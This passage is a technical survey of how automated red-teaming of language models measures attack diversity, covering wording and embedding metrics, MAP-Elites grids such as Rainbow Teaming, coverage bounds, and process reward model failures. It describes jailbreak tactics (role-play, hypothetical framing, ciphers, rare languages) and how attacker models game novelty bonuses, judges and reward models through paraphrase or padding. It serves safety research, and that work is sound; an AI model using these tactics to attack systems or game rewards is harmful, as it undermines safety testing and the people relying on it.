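In 2022, Perez and colleagues used Self-BLEU to compare six versions of an attacker, all based on the same 280-billion-parameter language model. For the zero-shot version, they prompted the model for a list of questions to ask someone. For the few-shot version, they added earlier questions to the prompt, favouring ones that had drawn offensive replies from the target. They fine-tuned a third version on the zero-shot questions that had drawn such replies, and trained three more by reinforcement learning, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last.

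They took 2,598 questions from each version, to match the size of a set written by paid human testers, and scored each question by its highest BLEU against 1,000 others from the same version. They also calculated the Zipf coefficient, which is higher when a few words make up most of the text; entropy, which is higher when many different phrases occur about equally often; and the percentage of three-word phrases that are unique.

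| Source of questions | Offensive replies (%) | Self-BLEU (0–100) | Zipf coefficient | Unique 3-grams (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 42.3 | 0.563 | 70.5 | 9.20 |
| Few-shot | 7.7 | 44.3 | 0.597 | 66.8 | 9.08 |
| Fine-tuned | 8.7 | 49.8 | 0.631 | 61.6 | 8.94 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.4 | 13.9 | 51.8 | 0.643 | 60.5 | 8.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.35 | 27.7 | 79.3 | 0.870 | 33.3 | 7.63 |
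| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.3 | 42.3 | 84.4 | 0.943 | 23.3 | 6.81 |
| Human testers | 11.7 | 48.5 | 0.623 | 69.1 | 9.25 |

All four statistics rank the six versions in the same order, from zero-shot generation as the most varied to reinforcement learning as the least. Ranking the versions by success exactly reverses this order. The agreement among the statistics is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four count words and phrases in the same texts. It also doesn't extend to the human testers, whose questions are the most varied by entropy but less varied than the few-shot questions by Self-BLEU.

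More successful attackers didn't always ask less varied questions. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter attacker, whose few-shot examples came almost entirely from the most successful questions, drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time with a Self-BLEU of only 33.7.

The run that scored 84.4 did collapse. Most of its questions contained the word "invisible", for instance asking what someone would do if they were invisible. Wording measures catch this kind of literal repetition well. They don't need a trained model, anyone can check the counts by hand, and a tester who gets a bad score can list the phrases responsible.

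Most of them also take very little compute. Self-BLEU is the exception because it compares every text with every other, which takes about ten billion comparisons for 100,000 inputs. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends a quick alternative, which is to compress all the texts together with a program such as gzip and measure how much they shrink, since repetitive text shrinks more. In its tests, the result correlated strongly with most of the n-gram scores but only weakly with Self-BLEU, so the paper suggests reporting both the compression result and Self-BLEU.

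### Wording scores in recent studies

In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite attack prompts from the point of view of an invented person, such as a historical revisionist or a stay-at-home mother. Their diversity score is 1 minus Self-BLEU, calculated on single words, so it ignores word order. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" count as identical.

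Without personas, the prompts scored 0.61 for diversity and succeeded 11% of the time. With the historical revisionist persona, the success rate rose to 28% and the diversity score fell to 0.51. Deng and colleagues think fixed expert personas score lower because all of a persona's prompts share some of its vocabulary. A second measure, which uses embeddings to compare how the successful prompts had changed from their starting points, showed practically no difference. The revisionist may therefore have narrowed the attacker's vocabulary without narrowing its choice of attacks, but neither measure is enough to establish this. When the system invented new personas of ordinary users during the search, the diversity score rose to 0.67 and the success rate was 15%.

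*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) uses wording measures throughout. The training reward includes Self-BLEU and an embedding measure. Self-BLEU and distinct-2 then help select the best version of the attacker, and the paper reports the same two scores as evidence of diversity. ToxiPrompt scored 0.030 on Self-BLEU and 0.946 on distinct-2, while the best scores among four earlier methods were 0.232 and 0.650.

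This is a large gap, but part of it may come from rewording. After the first stage of training, a second model paraphrases the best prompts, and the system keeps the paraphrases with the highest novelty scores. Lee and Lee present this as a way to increase variety while staying near effective prompts. But a paraphrase could easily exploit the same weakness as the original prompt and still improve both diversity scores. Paraphrasing did have another benefit, since removing it also made the target's replies less toxic.

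The diversity scores from the two studies can't be compared. Subtracting ToxiPrompt's Self-BLEU from 1 gives a diversity score of 0.97, but Self-BLEU counts phrases of up to four words, which texts share much less often than the single words that Deng and colleagues count.

### Correcting for length

Distinct-n falls as a text gets longer, even if the writer's choice of words is just as varied, because each added word is more likely to repeat an earlier one. Suppose a program picks words at random from a list of 1,000. On average, a text of 100 words will contain 95 different words, for a distinct-1 score of 0.95. A text of 1,000 words will contain 632, for a score of 0.63, and a text of 10,000 words will contain practically all 1,000, for a score of 0.10. An attacker that writes long prompts can therefore look more repetitive than one that writes short prompts.

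Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, correct for this by dividing by the number of different words that a random text of the same length would contain. For a text with *N* different words, *C* words in total and a vocabulary of size *V*, their expectation-adjusted score is

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

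In the example, this gives about 1 for all three texts. Liu and colleagues tested the correction on ten dialogue systems that people had rated for variety. The corrected score correlated slightly better with the ratings than the original score did, at 0.70 instead of 0.67 on one dataset and 0.60 instead of 0.56 on another.

The formula treats all words as equally likely, which isn't true of any real language. Liu and colleagues found that on Twitter posts, the corrected score still fell as the text got longer. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it describes the score as robust and independent of length.

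Comparing equal amounts of text is simpler. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) averages the scores of ten random samples of 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each. Hong and colleagues average over 100 random subsets of 100 inputs each, which equalizes the number of inputs but not their length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* cuts every text to the length of the shortest, but calls this crude because adding one system can require recalculating every system's scores. It also finds that Self-BLEU depends much less on length than distinct-n metrics do.

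### Earning the bonus without a new attack

Correcting for length doesn't help when an attacker learns to exploit the measure, which is easiest to do with synonyms. Replacing every second word removes all shared bigrams. For example, "Lock our front entrance before supper" keeps half the words of request A but none of its bigrams. If each of the six words had three interchangeable versions, the attacker could write the same request in 729 ways. Language models are well suited to this. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that they choose from larger groups of synonyms than human writers do.

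Padding can make a request count as different even if the attacker keeps every word of the original. An exact copy of request A has a BLEU score of 1 against A. Adding six random words that don't occur in A lowers the score to about 0.42, so the padded copy counts as more different from A than request B, which asks for the opposite and scores 0.76. Beutel and colleagues found that adding arbitrary text was an easy way for their attacker to increase its diversity. They therefore multiplied the reward by a factor that falls as attacks get longer, though never below 0.5. They also considered short attacks more valuable because real users are more likely to come across them.

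In the extreme case, a string of random letters shares no n-grams with anything in the archive, so it earns the full wording bonus every time. Hong and colleagues reward their attacker for both new wording and new meaning. In their experiments with chat-style instructions, which they wanted to resemble requests from real users, they added a penalty for gibberish. A publicly available classifier estimates the probability that an input is gibberish, and the system subtracts that probability from the reward. The classifier's definition of gibberish includes random letters, strings of unrelated words and mildly ungrammatical sentences. All the attackers learned to avoid most of the penalty.

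A penalty like this can discourage real discoveries. Some jailbreaks look like nonsense but work reliably, and a classifier trained on English might mistake a request in a rare language for gibberish.

### Wording and the five example failures

Among the five example failures, wording measures mostly produce false splits. Failure 2 completely rewords failure 1, so it counts as new and earns a full bonus.

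The result for failure 3 depends on how the attacker writes it. If the attacker copies failure 1 and changes only the topic, the overlap is high and the measure correctly groups these two, but it still separates both from failure 2. If the attacker writes a new story, all three count as different. Failure 4 correctly counts as different from the first three, but only because it is in another language. A translation of failure 1 into a language that the safety training covered well would earn the same bonus as failure 4, even though it exposes the same weakness as failure 1.

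False merges happen when a small change in wording produces a very different failure. Failure 5 is a harmless exchange that the judge misread. Suppose the attacker makes the request dangerous by changing one word, and the target still answers it. The target now needs retraining, whereas the original failure showed a need for a better judge. Because the two are worded almost identically, the new version earns almost no bonus, and a tester who deletes near-duplicates might throw away the only real failure.

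## Difference in meaning, measured with sentence embeddings

A wording measure rates "Lock the front door before dinner" and "Secure our main entrance ahead of supper" as unrelated, although they mean nearly the same thing. Sentence embeddings address this because the encoder places texts with similar meanings close together.

Testers usually compare two embeddings *u* and *v* by the angle between them:

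$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6 and a distance of 0.4.

### From distance to novelty

A novelty bonus scores a new input by comparing it with a whole archive. The bonus can be the input's average distance to every entry in the archive, or to only the *k* nearest entries. It can also be the amount by which the input raises a score for the variety of the whole set.

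Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a set-level score based on the way ecologists count species. For *n* texts, they build a table *K* of the similarities between every pair, divide it by *n*, and compute its eigenvalues λ, which show how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

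The result is an effective number of different texts. It equals 1 if all the texts are identical and *n* if they are all completely dissimilar.

The three methods can disagree completely. Suppose an archive holds seven identical inputs about one subject, and one input about each of three others. The four subjects are at right angles to each other, so the distance between any two is 1. The Vendi Score of this archive is 2.56, well below 4 because one subject dominates. The attacker can now submit one of three inputs:

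- a repeat, which is an exact copy of one of the three single inputs;
- a blend, which has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the four subjects;
- a departure, which has a similarity of 0.6 to the dominant subject and 0 to the others, because the rest of it is about something new.

| Input | Average distance | Distance to nearest entry | Increase in Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | **0.90** | 0 | 0.25 |
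| Blend | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.15 |
| Departure | 0.58 | 0.40 | **0.39** |

Average distance gives the largest bonus to an exact copy, because the copy is far from the seven inputs that dominate the archive. The nearest-entry measure gives the largest bonus to the blend, which isn't close to any one input but contains nothing new. The Vendi Score gives the largest bonus to the only input with new material. It also gives the copy some bonus, because a second input on a rare subject makes the archive more balanced.

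Friedman and Dieng also point out that an average becomes less sensitive as variety grows. With two equally common, unrelated kinds of text, the average distance between randomly chosen texts is 0.5. With four kinds it is 0.75 and with eight it is 0.875, while the Vendi Score doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8.

Average distance also doesn't reflect whether features vary together. Suppose two attacks have a similarity of 1 if they share both subject and tactic, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. One attacker always uses role-play for fraud and false authority for weapons. Another uses both tactics equally often for both subjects. The average distance is 0.5 for both attackers, but the Vendi Score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second.

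The Vendi Score takes more computation. The time generally grows with the cube of the number of texts, *n*. When the similarities come from embeddings of length *d*, a shortcut reduces this to about *d*²*n* steps, which is manageable even for 100,000 texts. The choice of encoder matters more than the choice of formula, because all three methods can only count differences that affect the embeddings.

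### Curiosity-driven red teaming

The method that made embedding bonuses popular is now mainly of historical interest, since its models are tiny by current standards. Hong and colleagues added two novelty bonuses to the attacker's reward in 2024. One was the negative of Self-BLEU, averaged over several phrase lengths. The other used embeddings φ to compare a new input *x* with the archive *A* of everything the attacker had written during training:

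$$B_{\cos}(x) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x' \in A} \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))$$

The published formula is a sum, without the division, but later work treats it as an average. The harm score and both bonuses had a weight of 1, and the entropy bonus had a weight of 0.01.

The attacker was GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. In one experiment, it added a few words to the opening of a film review, and the target, another GPT-2, continued the text. In a second experiment, the attacker was given three ordinary instructions and wrote a fourth. The target was either a small instruction-following version of GPT-2 or the larger Dolly-v2-7B. A hate-speech classifier scored the replies.

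On film reviews, the new attacker drew toxic replies about as often as an attacker trained on success alone, and its inputs were much more varied by both measures. On instructions, it also drew toxic replies more often. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful inputs were harder to find there, so exploring more widely helped. Raising the randomness of the ordinary attacker's output also increased variety, but by much less.

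In separate tests of the bonuses, the wording bonus alone increased embedding diversity as well as wording diversity. A rise in embedding diversity can therefore come partly from new wording, so the two scores shouldn't count as independent evidence.

In their best-known result, the attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies a classifier rated as toxic from Llama 2 7B Chat, a model trained to avoid toxic replies. Sixteen people who wrote 100 prompts between them found none. However, some of the published examples aren't toxic. In one, the model politely denies that college football exists, which the classifier rated 51% likely to be toxic. In another, rated 85%, it says that children can't do anything for their parents. Both replies are wrong but harmless in tone, so the classifier misjudged them, as in failure 5. Hong and colleagues chose these examples themselves, so the 196 prompts probably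 include many more such errors.

A novelty bonus can make this problem worse. If certain polite phrases cause a judge to make an error, an attacker can trigger the same error with questions about football, cooking and medicine, and an embedding measure will reward each one as a new failure.

### Why averages stagnate

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, argue that the embedding bonus loses its effect as the archive grows. If the archive holds *t* inputs and the attacker submits a near-copy of its latest one, the bonus changes by an amount Δ within these limits:

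$$\frac{\epsilon - 2}{t+1} \le \Delta \le \frac{\epsilon}{t+1}$$

Here ε is the small distance between the two inputs. With 10,000 inputs in the archive, a repeat therefore reduces the bonus by at most 0.0002. If the attacker finds an input at a distance of 1 from all 10,000 and submits 100 exact copies, the next copy still earns a bonus of 0.99.

Another weakness of the average is that it depends on the archive only through the mean of all the embeddings, each scaled to the same length. The attacker therefore gets the most reward by moving directly away from that mean. In a large archive the mean hardly moves, so the best direction stays about the same for a long time. This fits Zhao and colleagues' plots, in which the embeddings from Hong and colleagues' method drifted mostly in one direction during training.

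Their remedy is to average over only the 16 nearest entries. After 16 exact copies, all the nearest neighbours are copies and the bonus is at its minimum, however large the archive is. They also stopped giving the attacker more reward for more harmful replies, and only require it to keep the average harm score above a threshold. They treat gibberish in a similar way.

Because the method combines two changes, the most useful comparison includes a version with only the thresholds. All three attackers here succeeded about 69% of the time, and higher scores mean more variety:

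| Attacker | 1 − Self-BLEU | Vendi Score, wording | Average distance | Vendi Score, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' method | 0.802 | 0.559 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| Thresholds, average over whole archive | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.411 | 0.117 |
| Thresholds, 16 nearest entries | 0.834 | 0.964 | 0.391 | 0.123 |

The Vendi Scores are based on samples of 1,000 texts and are presumably divided by 1,000. If so, the last attacker's texts are as varied as 123 completely dissimilar ones, compared with 84 for Hong and colleagues' method.

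Most of that gain came from the thresholds. Switching to nearest neighbours raised the embedding score only from 0.117 to 0.123, an increase smaller than the standard error across three runs. The attacker rewarded for average distance scored best on that measure, as expected, and worse on the other three. The argument about stagnation is sound, but these results don't show that preventing stagnation makes a large difference.

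Zhao and colleagues also retrained copies of a small target model on successful attacks paired with refusals, mixed with twice as many ordinary instructions. The copy trained on DiveR-CT's attacks resisted three outside collections of attacks better than the copies trained on attacks from older methods. This is better evidence than the diversity scores, but it doesn't show which of the two changes helped.

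### What a falling score can mean

In November 2026, Tava used an embedding score only as a yardstick, in an attempt to reproduce an earlier report that attackers lose diversity when they train alongside their targets. The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, earned a reward only for success, while Phi-4-mini, the target, learned to refuse the successful attacks. At regular intervals, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. For each request *b*, Tava calculated the average distance *d* between its attacks, and compared the total with that of the untrained attacker:

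$$\text{retention} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}$$

Comparing only attacks on the same request keeps a change of subject from counting as variety.

By the end of the three runs, spread had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of its initial value, though in two of them it first rose to more than 1.4 times that value during the first two updates. From start to end of the runs, the share of requests for which the first attack worked against the original target rose from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%.

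Part of the loss reflects length. Even before training, pairs of long attacks were closer together (average distance about 0.20) than pairs of short ones (about 0.25). During training, the attacks in two of the runs grew to roughly twice their original length. An attacker that only wrote more would therefore seem to lose variety. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length explains about a fifth of the apparent loss. The correction is incomplete because the longest category had no upper limit, and by the end most attacks in two of the runs fell into it.

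The attacker's tactics changed too. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end. Requests to put the content into another format, such as a list or a translation, fell from 53% to 16%.

The individual runs don't support the conclusion that the loss of spread measures this loss of tactics. Hypothetical framing had 79% of the successes by the end of the first run but only 32% by the end of the third, where three other tactics had between 17% and 30% each. If spread mainly reflected tactics, the first run should have lost much more of it than the third, but the two runs kept almost the same amount, at 0.64 and 0.62.

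Even this comparison is uncertain, because the labels aren't independent of the spread. Tava used the same encoder to measure the spread and to label each attack with the closest of seven short descriptions. No person checked the labels. The spread did fall, but the measure combines tactics, length, phrasing and detail in unknown proportions.

### Subject outweighs tactic

General-purpose encoders learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, or two descriptions of the same event. This makes them good at search, where a question about tax should match a page about tax whether the page is a story, a list or a legal notice. The same training teaches an encoder to give little weight to how a request is presented, and presentation is what distinguishes many attacks.

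*CoFiBreak* measured the size of the effect. It compared attacks on 50 harmful requests, using two encoders and two lists of tactics, and reports the average cosine similarity for three kinds of pair:

| List of tactics and encoder | Same request, same tactic | Same request, different tactic | Different request, same tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
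| Déjà Vu, text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP, text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

Changing the tactic lowers the similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the request lowers it by 0.28 to 0.37. An attacker therefore earns a larger bonus by keeping its tactic and changing the request than by doing the reverse.

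The table also shows that comparing attacks on a single request doesn't fully solve the problem. In the first row, two attacks with the same request and tactic are 0.28 apart, and two with the same request but different tactics are 0.35 apart, so about four fifths of the latter distance has nothing to do with tactics. *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the average distance between attacks on the same goal to measure diversity in strategy. Based on these figures, most of such a score would come from something other than strategy.

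Attacks on the same subject can also differ in important ways that embeddings miss. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) plotted embeddings of attacks from several methods and found that they overlapped with the plain requests the methods started from. They reasonably conclude that the attacks lack semantic variety, but the methods work differently. One appends an optimized string to the request, and another wraps the request in a programming task. A target could easily resist one and not the other, yet an archive based on embeddings could treat them as near-duplicates.

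A more direct remedy is to remove the subject from the embeddings before comparing them. Beutel and colleagues did this in 2024, and *CoFiBreak* does it with a method called LEACE, which changes the embeddings so that no linear classifier can predict which request an attack was written for. Across all requests in one benchmark, attacks from a method called ADV-LLM had an average distance of 0.305 before the subject was removed and 0.004 after, so practically all of their apparent variety had come from the testers' list of requests. For another method, TROJail, the distance fell only from 0.393 to 0.340.

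*CoFiBreak* itself rose from joint fifth place among ten methods to first, but this ranking favours it because it had trained on distances with the subject removed. A small test on 30 requests is more informative because it measured distance between attacks on the same request without removing the subject. Training on the corrected embeddings gave a distance of 0.26, compared with 0.22 for the raw ones. First attempts succeeded slightly less often, at 67% instead of 71%.

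Even with the subject removed, length, tone, format and incidental details still affect the embedding along with the tactic. A bonus for raw distance also doesn't guarantee a wide range of subjects, because an encoder responds to many features of a text and the attacker will change whichever is easiest. *RedTopic* (2025) notes that an attacker trained for variety in both wording and embeddings still covered few topics, and *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that embedding diversity need not bring variety in attack style or category of harm.

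### Meaning and the five example failures

Embeddings correct the worst error of the wording measures. Failure 2 is failure 1 in different words, so their embeddings are similar and the second gets only a small bonus.

Failures 1 and 3 use the same fictional framing to ask about different topics. In *CoFiBreak*'s terms, they have different requests and the same tactic, and such pairs typically have a similarity of 0.35 to 0.40. Most encoders would therefore count them as different, which is a false split because the same repair fixes both.

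Failure 4 is the same request as failure 1, but without the fiction and in a rare language. Developers usually train multilingual encoders to give a sentence and its translation nearly the same embedding. If that works for the rare language, failures 1 and 4 count as the same request presented differently, with a similarity of perhaps 0.55 to 0.65. A tester who treats any pair with a similarity above 0.5 as duplicates would then merge failures 1 and 4 and split failures 1 and 3, the opposite of what the repair test shows. Over all ten pairs, that tester would make two of the three possible false splits and two of the seven possible false merges, assuming that failure 5 is about an unrelated subject. Sorting the failures by topic would produce the same errors.

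An encoder trained only on English would probably place failure 4 far from the others, but it would reward any translation, as a wording measure does. A multilingual encoder avoids rewarding translations that reveal nothing new, but it also hides a real weakness.

### Choosing or training another encoder

In *CoFiBreak*'s figures, text-embedding-3-large and Qwen3-Embedding-8B both respond at least twice as strongly to a change of request as to a change of tactic. Text-embedding-3-large responds more strongly to tactic and less strongly to request than Qwen3-Embedding-8B does. This gives some support to the defence that these are faults of particular encoders, but the difference between the two is small.

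Testers could instead train an encoder on tactics. The usual method is to show it three texts at a time: an anchor *a*, a text *p* that should be close to it, and a text *n* that should be farther away. Training then reduces the loss

$$L = \max\left(0,\ \cos(a, n) - \cos(a, p) + m\right)$$

where *m* is the margin by which *p* should be closer. For the example, the anchor is failure 1, *p* is failure 3 and *n* is failure 4. If their similarities to the anchor start at 0.35 and 0.65 and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero when failure 3 is closer to failure 1 than failure 4 is, by at least 0.2. With enough examples of the same tactic applied to different subjects, the encoder should learn to ignore the subject.

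It is hard to decide which texts belong together. If people sort the examples by tactic, the encoder learns their categories and may misplace a tactic they didn't think of, even though a novelty bonus is meant to encourage finding such tactics. Tactics also don't always match failure mechanisms, so labels from repair tests would be better. A few hundred failures with known repairs could provide thousands of training examples, and the encoder could then estimate which new failures share a mechanism without repairing the target each time. It would need retraining for each new target, because failures may group differently.

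An attacker can also exploit any fixed encoder. Suppose the encoder places a text about two unrelated subjects midway between them. Adding a paragraph about gardening to an old attack would then move it by a distance of 0.29, more than twice as far as a change of tactic typically does. Zhao and colleagues used the same encoder, MiniLM, for the bonus and the final scores, so their embedding scores can't be used to detect this kind of exploitation. Using a different encoder for the final scores would expose tricks that work on only one of them, but the gardening paragraph would probably move the text in any general-purpose encoder. Embedding only the attack also can't show whether the target ignored the paragraph, so some methods embed the target's response as well.

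## Difference in attack style and harm category

Embeddings respond mainly to the subject of a text, and an attacker can shift them with an irrelevant paragraph. Testers can avoid both problems by deciding in advance which differences count. They write one list of attack styles, such as role-play and false authority, and another of harm categories, such as fraud and weapons. They then give each failure one label from each list. These labels, called descriptors, place the failure in one cell of a grid. Two failures count as different only if they belong in different cells.

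### Filling a grid

The usual way to search such a grid is MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described for engineering problems such as robot design. Most search algorithms look for the single best solution. MAP-Elites looks for the best solution of each kind, for example the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. It works as follows:

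1. The user chooses a score to maximize and one or more descriptors.
2. The user divides each descriptor into a limited number of values, which gives a grid of cells.
3. The program generates some random solutions and puts each one in its cell.
4. The program picks a filled cell at random and makes a slightly changed copy, or mutation, of the solution stored there.
5. The program measures the copy's descriptors and score. If the copy's cell is empty, the program stores it. If the cell is occupied, the program keeps whichever solution scores higher.
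6. The program repeats steps 4 and 5 until it runs out of time or money.

Suppose a red-teaming grid has two styles, role-play and false authority, and two harm categories, fraud and weapons. The archive holds one attack, a role-play about fraud with a harm score of 0.7. A mutation turns it into a false claim of authority about fraud, which scores only 0.3. A search for success alone would discard this attack, but MAP-Elites stores it because its cell is empty. The next mutation is another role-play about fraud. It scores 0.6, below the 0.7 of the attack already in that cell, so MAP-Elites discards it, however original its wording. The rule acts like an all-or-nothing novelty bonus, because a new attack has to beat an existing harm score only if its cell is occupied.

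Mouret and Clune point out that some cells may stay empty, either because no solution has that combination of descriptors or because the search failed to find one. The finished grid looks the same in both cases. They also note that many different solutions can belong in the same cell.

### Grids of attacks

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to red teaming language models. Its grid has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten harm categories and ten attack styles. The system chooses a cell before mutating an attack, rather than mutating first and then measuring where the result belongs, and it favours cells whose current attacks are weak. A language model then rewrites a stored attack to fit the chosen cell, once for the harm category and once for the style. The system discards about 24% of the rewrites because their wording is too close to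 the original. A judge compares the target's responses to the new attack and to the one already in the cell, and the system keeps the attack that drew the more harmful response.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the attacks in the archive worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The method did worse when it was simplified to write every attack from scratch, or to rewrite attacks only within their own cells. Attacks from one cell therefore help to fill others. Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that the method also contributed to safety work on Meta's Llama 3 models.

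Rainbow Teaming produces a list of attacks. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* instead trains attackers that can keep writing new ones. Its grid has 14 harm categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. Four copies of GPT-2 each specialize in some of the styles, and every 400 training steps the system reassigns the styles according to what each copy writes most often. An attacker that is asked for category *c* and style *s* earns this reward for an attack *x*:

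$$r(c, s, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[p(c \mid x, y)\; p(s \mid x)\; R(y)\right]$$

The reward is *R(y)*, the harm score of the target's answer *y*, multiplied by the probabilities that judges assign to the requested category and style. An attack with a harm score of 0.9 and a category probability of 0.8 receives a reward of 0.65 if its style probability is 0.9, but only 0.07 if its style probability is 0.1.

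These are the percentages of cells that each method filled:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40 | 66 | 46 |
| GFlowNets | 74 | 75 | 80 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96 | 98 | 98 |

The comparison with Rainbow Teaming isn't quite fair, because the trained attackers started from a stronger set of attacks. GFlowNets, which sample attacks in proportion to their reward, started from the same set as the trained attackers. They scored lower on difference in style and category because their reward, unlike the trained attackers', didn't include either.

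*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used different descriptors: six strategies, six encodings (ways of disguising the text, such as a simple cipher) and six length ranges. The search filled only 36 of the 216 cells. Every attack carried the same placeholder request, so its length depended mostly on the strategy and encoding. Many of the empty cells were therefore probably impossible to fill.

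Even a sparse grid can show which combinations matter. On a scale where 0.4 means an ambiguous reply and 1 means full compliance, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.8 when a hypothetical framing was combined with a cipher, while disguising the text without a framing drew only ambiguous replies from most models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above 0.4. All these models are now old, and the search was small, with 30 generations of 30 attacks.

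### What coverage can guarantee

A high coverage figure sounds like a guarantee, but it can refer to very different achievements. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, distinguish three kinds of cell:

- A visited cell is one in which the search has tested at least one attack.
- An exploited cell is one in which the search has found a failure.
- A repaired cell is one for which the developer has established, after the repair, an upper limit on the severity of any failure that remains.

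Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming's figures of 96% to 98% are the share of cells visited. On Gemma 2, the filled cells had an average harm score of about 0.62. Unmodified benchmark questions also "covered" 12% of the cells on that model, with an average harm score of only about 0.12. Rainbow Teaming's 92% is closer to the share of cells exploited, because its archives held an attack in all 100 cells.

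Retraining a model on one attack from a cell doesn't necessarily repair the cell, because it may contain other attacks that still work. Even if a developer really has repaired 96% of the cells, the worst remaining failure may be as severe as before. Shihab and Afrin prove that the worst severity doesn't have to fall in proportion to the share of cells repaired. If 100 cells each contain a failure of severity 1, the maximum, and the developer repairs 99 of them perfectly, the worst remaining failure still has a severity of 1.

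They also ran the calculation on an artificial grid of 576 cells, where they knew each cell's severity. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and a simulated repair reduced the severity of each visited cell to 0.017.

| Cells repaired | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

Going from 55% to 82% made no difference to the worst case, because the most severe remaining cell was not among those repaired.

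The fraction of repaired cells does limit the average severity. If ρ is that fraction and ε is the highest severity left in any repaired cell, then

$$\text{average severity} \le \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)(U + \zeta)$$

where *U* is the worst severity among the unrepaired cells before the repair, and ζ is the most that the repair makes any of them worse. In the artificial grid ζ is zero, so at 96% the average is at most about 0.04. That is reassuring if users come across failures at random. It is much less so if someone is looking for the worst one.

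To limit the worst case, a tester needs to know how far every possible attack is from one that the tester has checked. Let *B* be the set of attacks tested after the repair, and let ε now be the highest severity among them. Then for every possible attack *z*,

$$\text{severity}(z) \le \varepsilon + L\, r(B)$$

The covering radius *r(B)* is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one. The Lipschitz constant *L* is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. An untested attack can't be much worse than a tested one if the two are close together and severity changes gradually. If no tested attack has a severity above ε = 0.02, and *L* = 0.5 and *r(B)* = 0.2, then no possible attack can have a severity above 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.12.

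Shihab and Afrin tried the formula on a real archive with 25 cells, one for each combination of five attack types and five sizes. They used 0.46 for *L*, the steepest change they had observed. The limit was 0.48 whether they counted 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells as tested, because at least one type of attack was still missing. It fell to 0.02 only when they counted all 25. They stress that even 0.02 isn't a real guarantee, because the true *L* may be higher and their distance treats two attacks in the same cell as identical.

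The formula also depends on choosing a suitable distance, a problem it shares with novelty bonuses. Changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one. If two attacks are 0.05 apart and their severities differ by 0.9, *L* is at least 18. The limit then stays above 1, and so is uninformative, unless every possible attack is within about 0.055 of a tested one.

### Whether a varied archive makes a better repair

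Shihab and Afrin's real targets were process reward models, which score the individual steps of a piece of reasoning. Developers use them to choose between solutions and to train other models. A failure here is an edit that makes a correct solution wrong but raises its score, and its severity is how much the score rises.

In the main experiment, the search found 44 failures of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, spread over 10 of the 25 cells. Nearly all had a simple cause. The system averaged the scores of the steps, so adding steps that score above the average raises the total. If a solution has *k* steps with an average score of *r̄*, adding *m* steps with an average of *ū* changes the score by

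$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar{u} - \bar{r})$$

If four steps average 0.6, adding four that average 0.9 raises the score to 0.75, even if the final answer is now wrong. The added text doesn't have to be deceptive. In a control experiment, all 47 failures came from two kinds of meaningless padding, and none came from three kinds of edit that only introduced errors.

When the researchers used the lowest step score instead of the average, one of 44 failures remained. By the repair test, the ten cells therefore contained mostly one failure mechanism. The change fixed a smaller share of failures on harder problems, where 19 of 41 remained, but the largest rise in score fell from 0.23 to 0.02.

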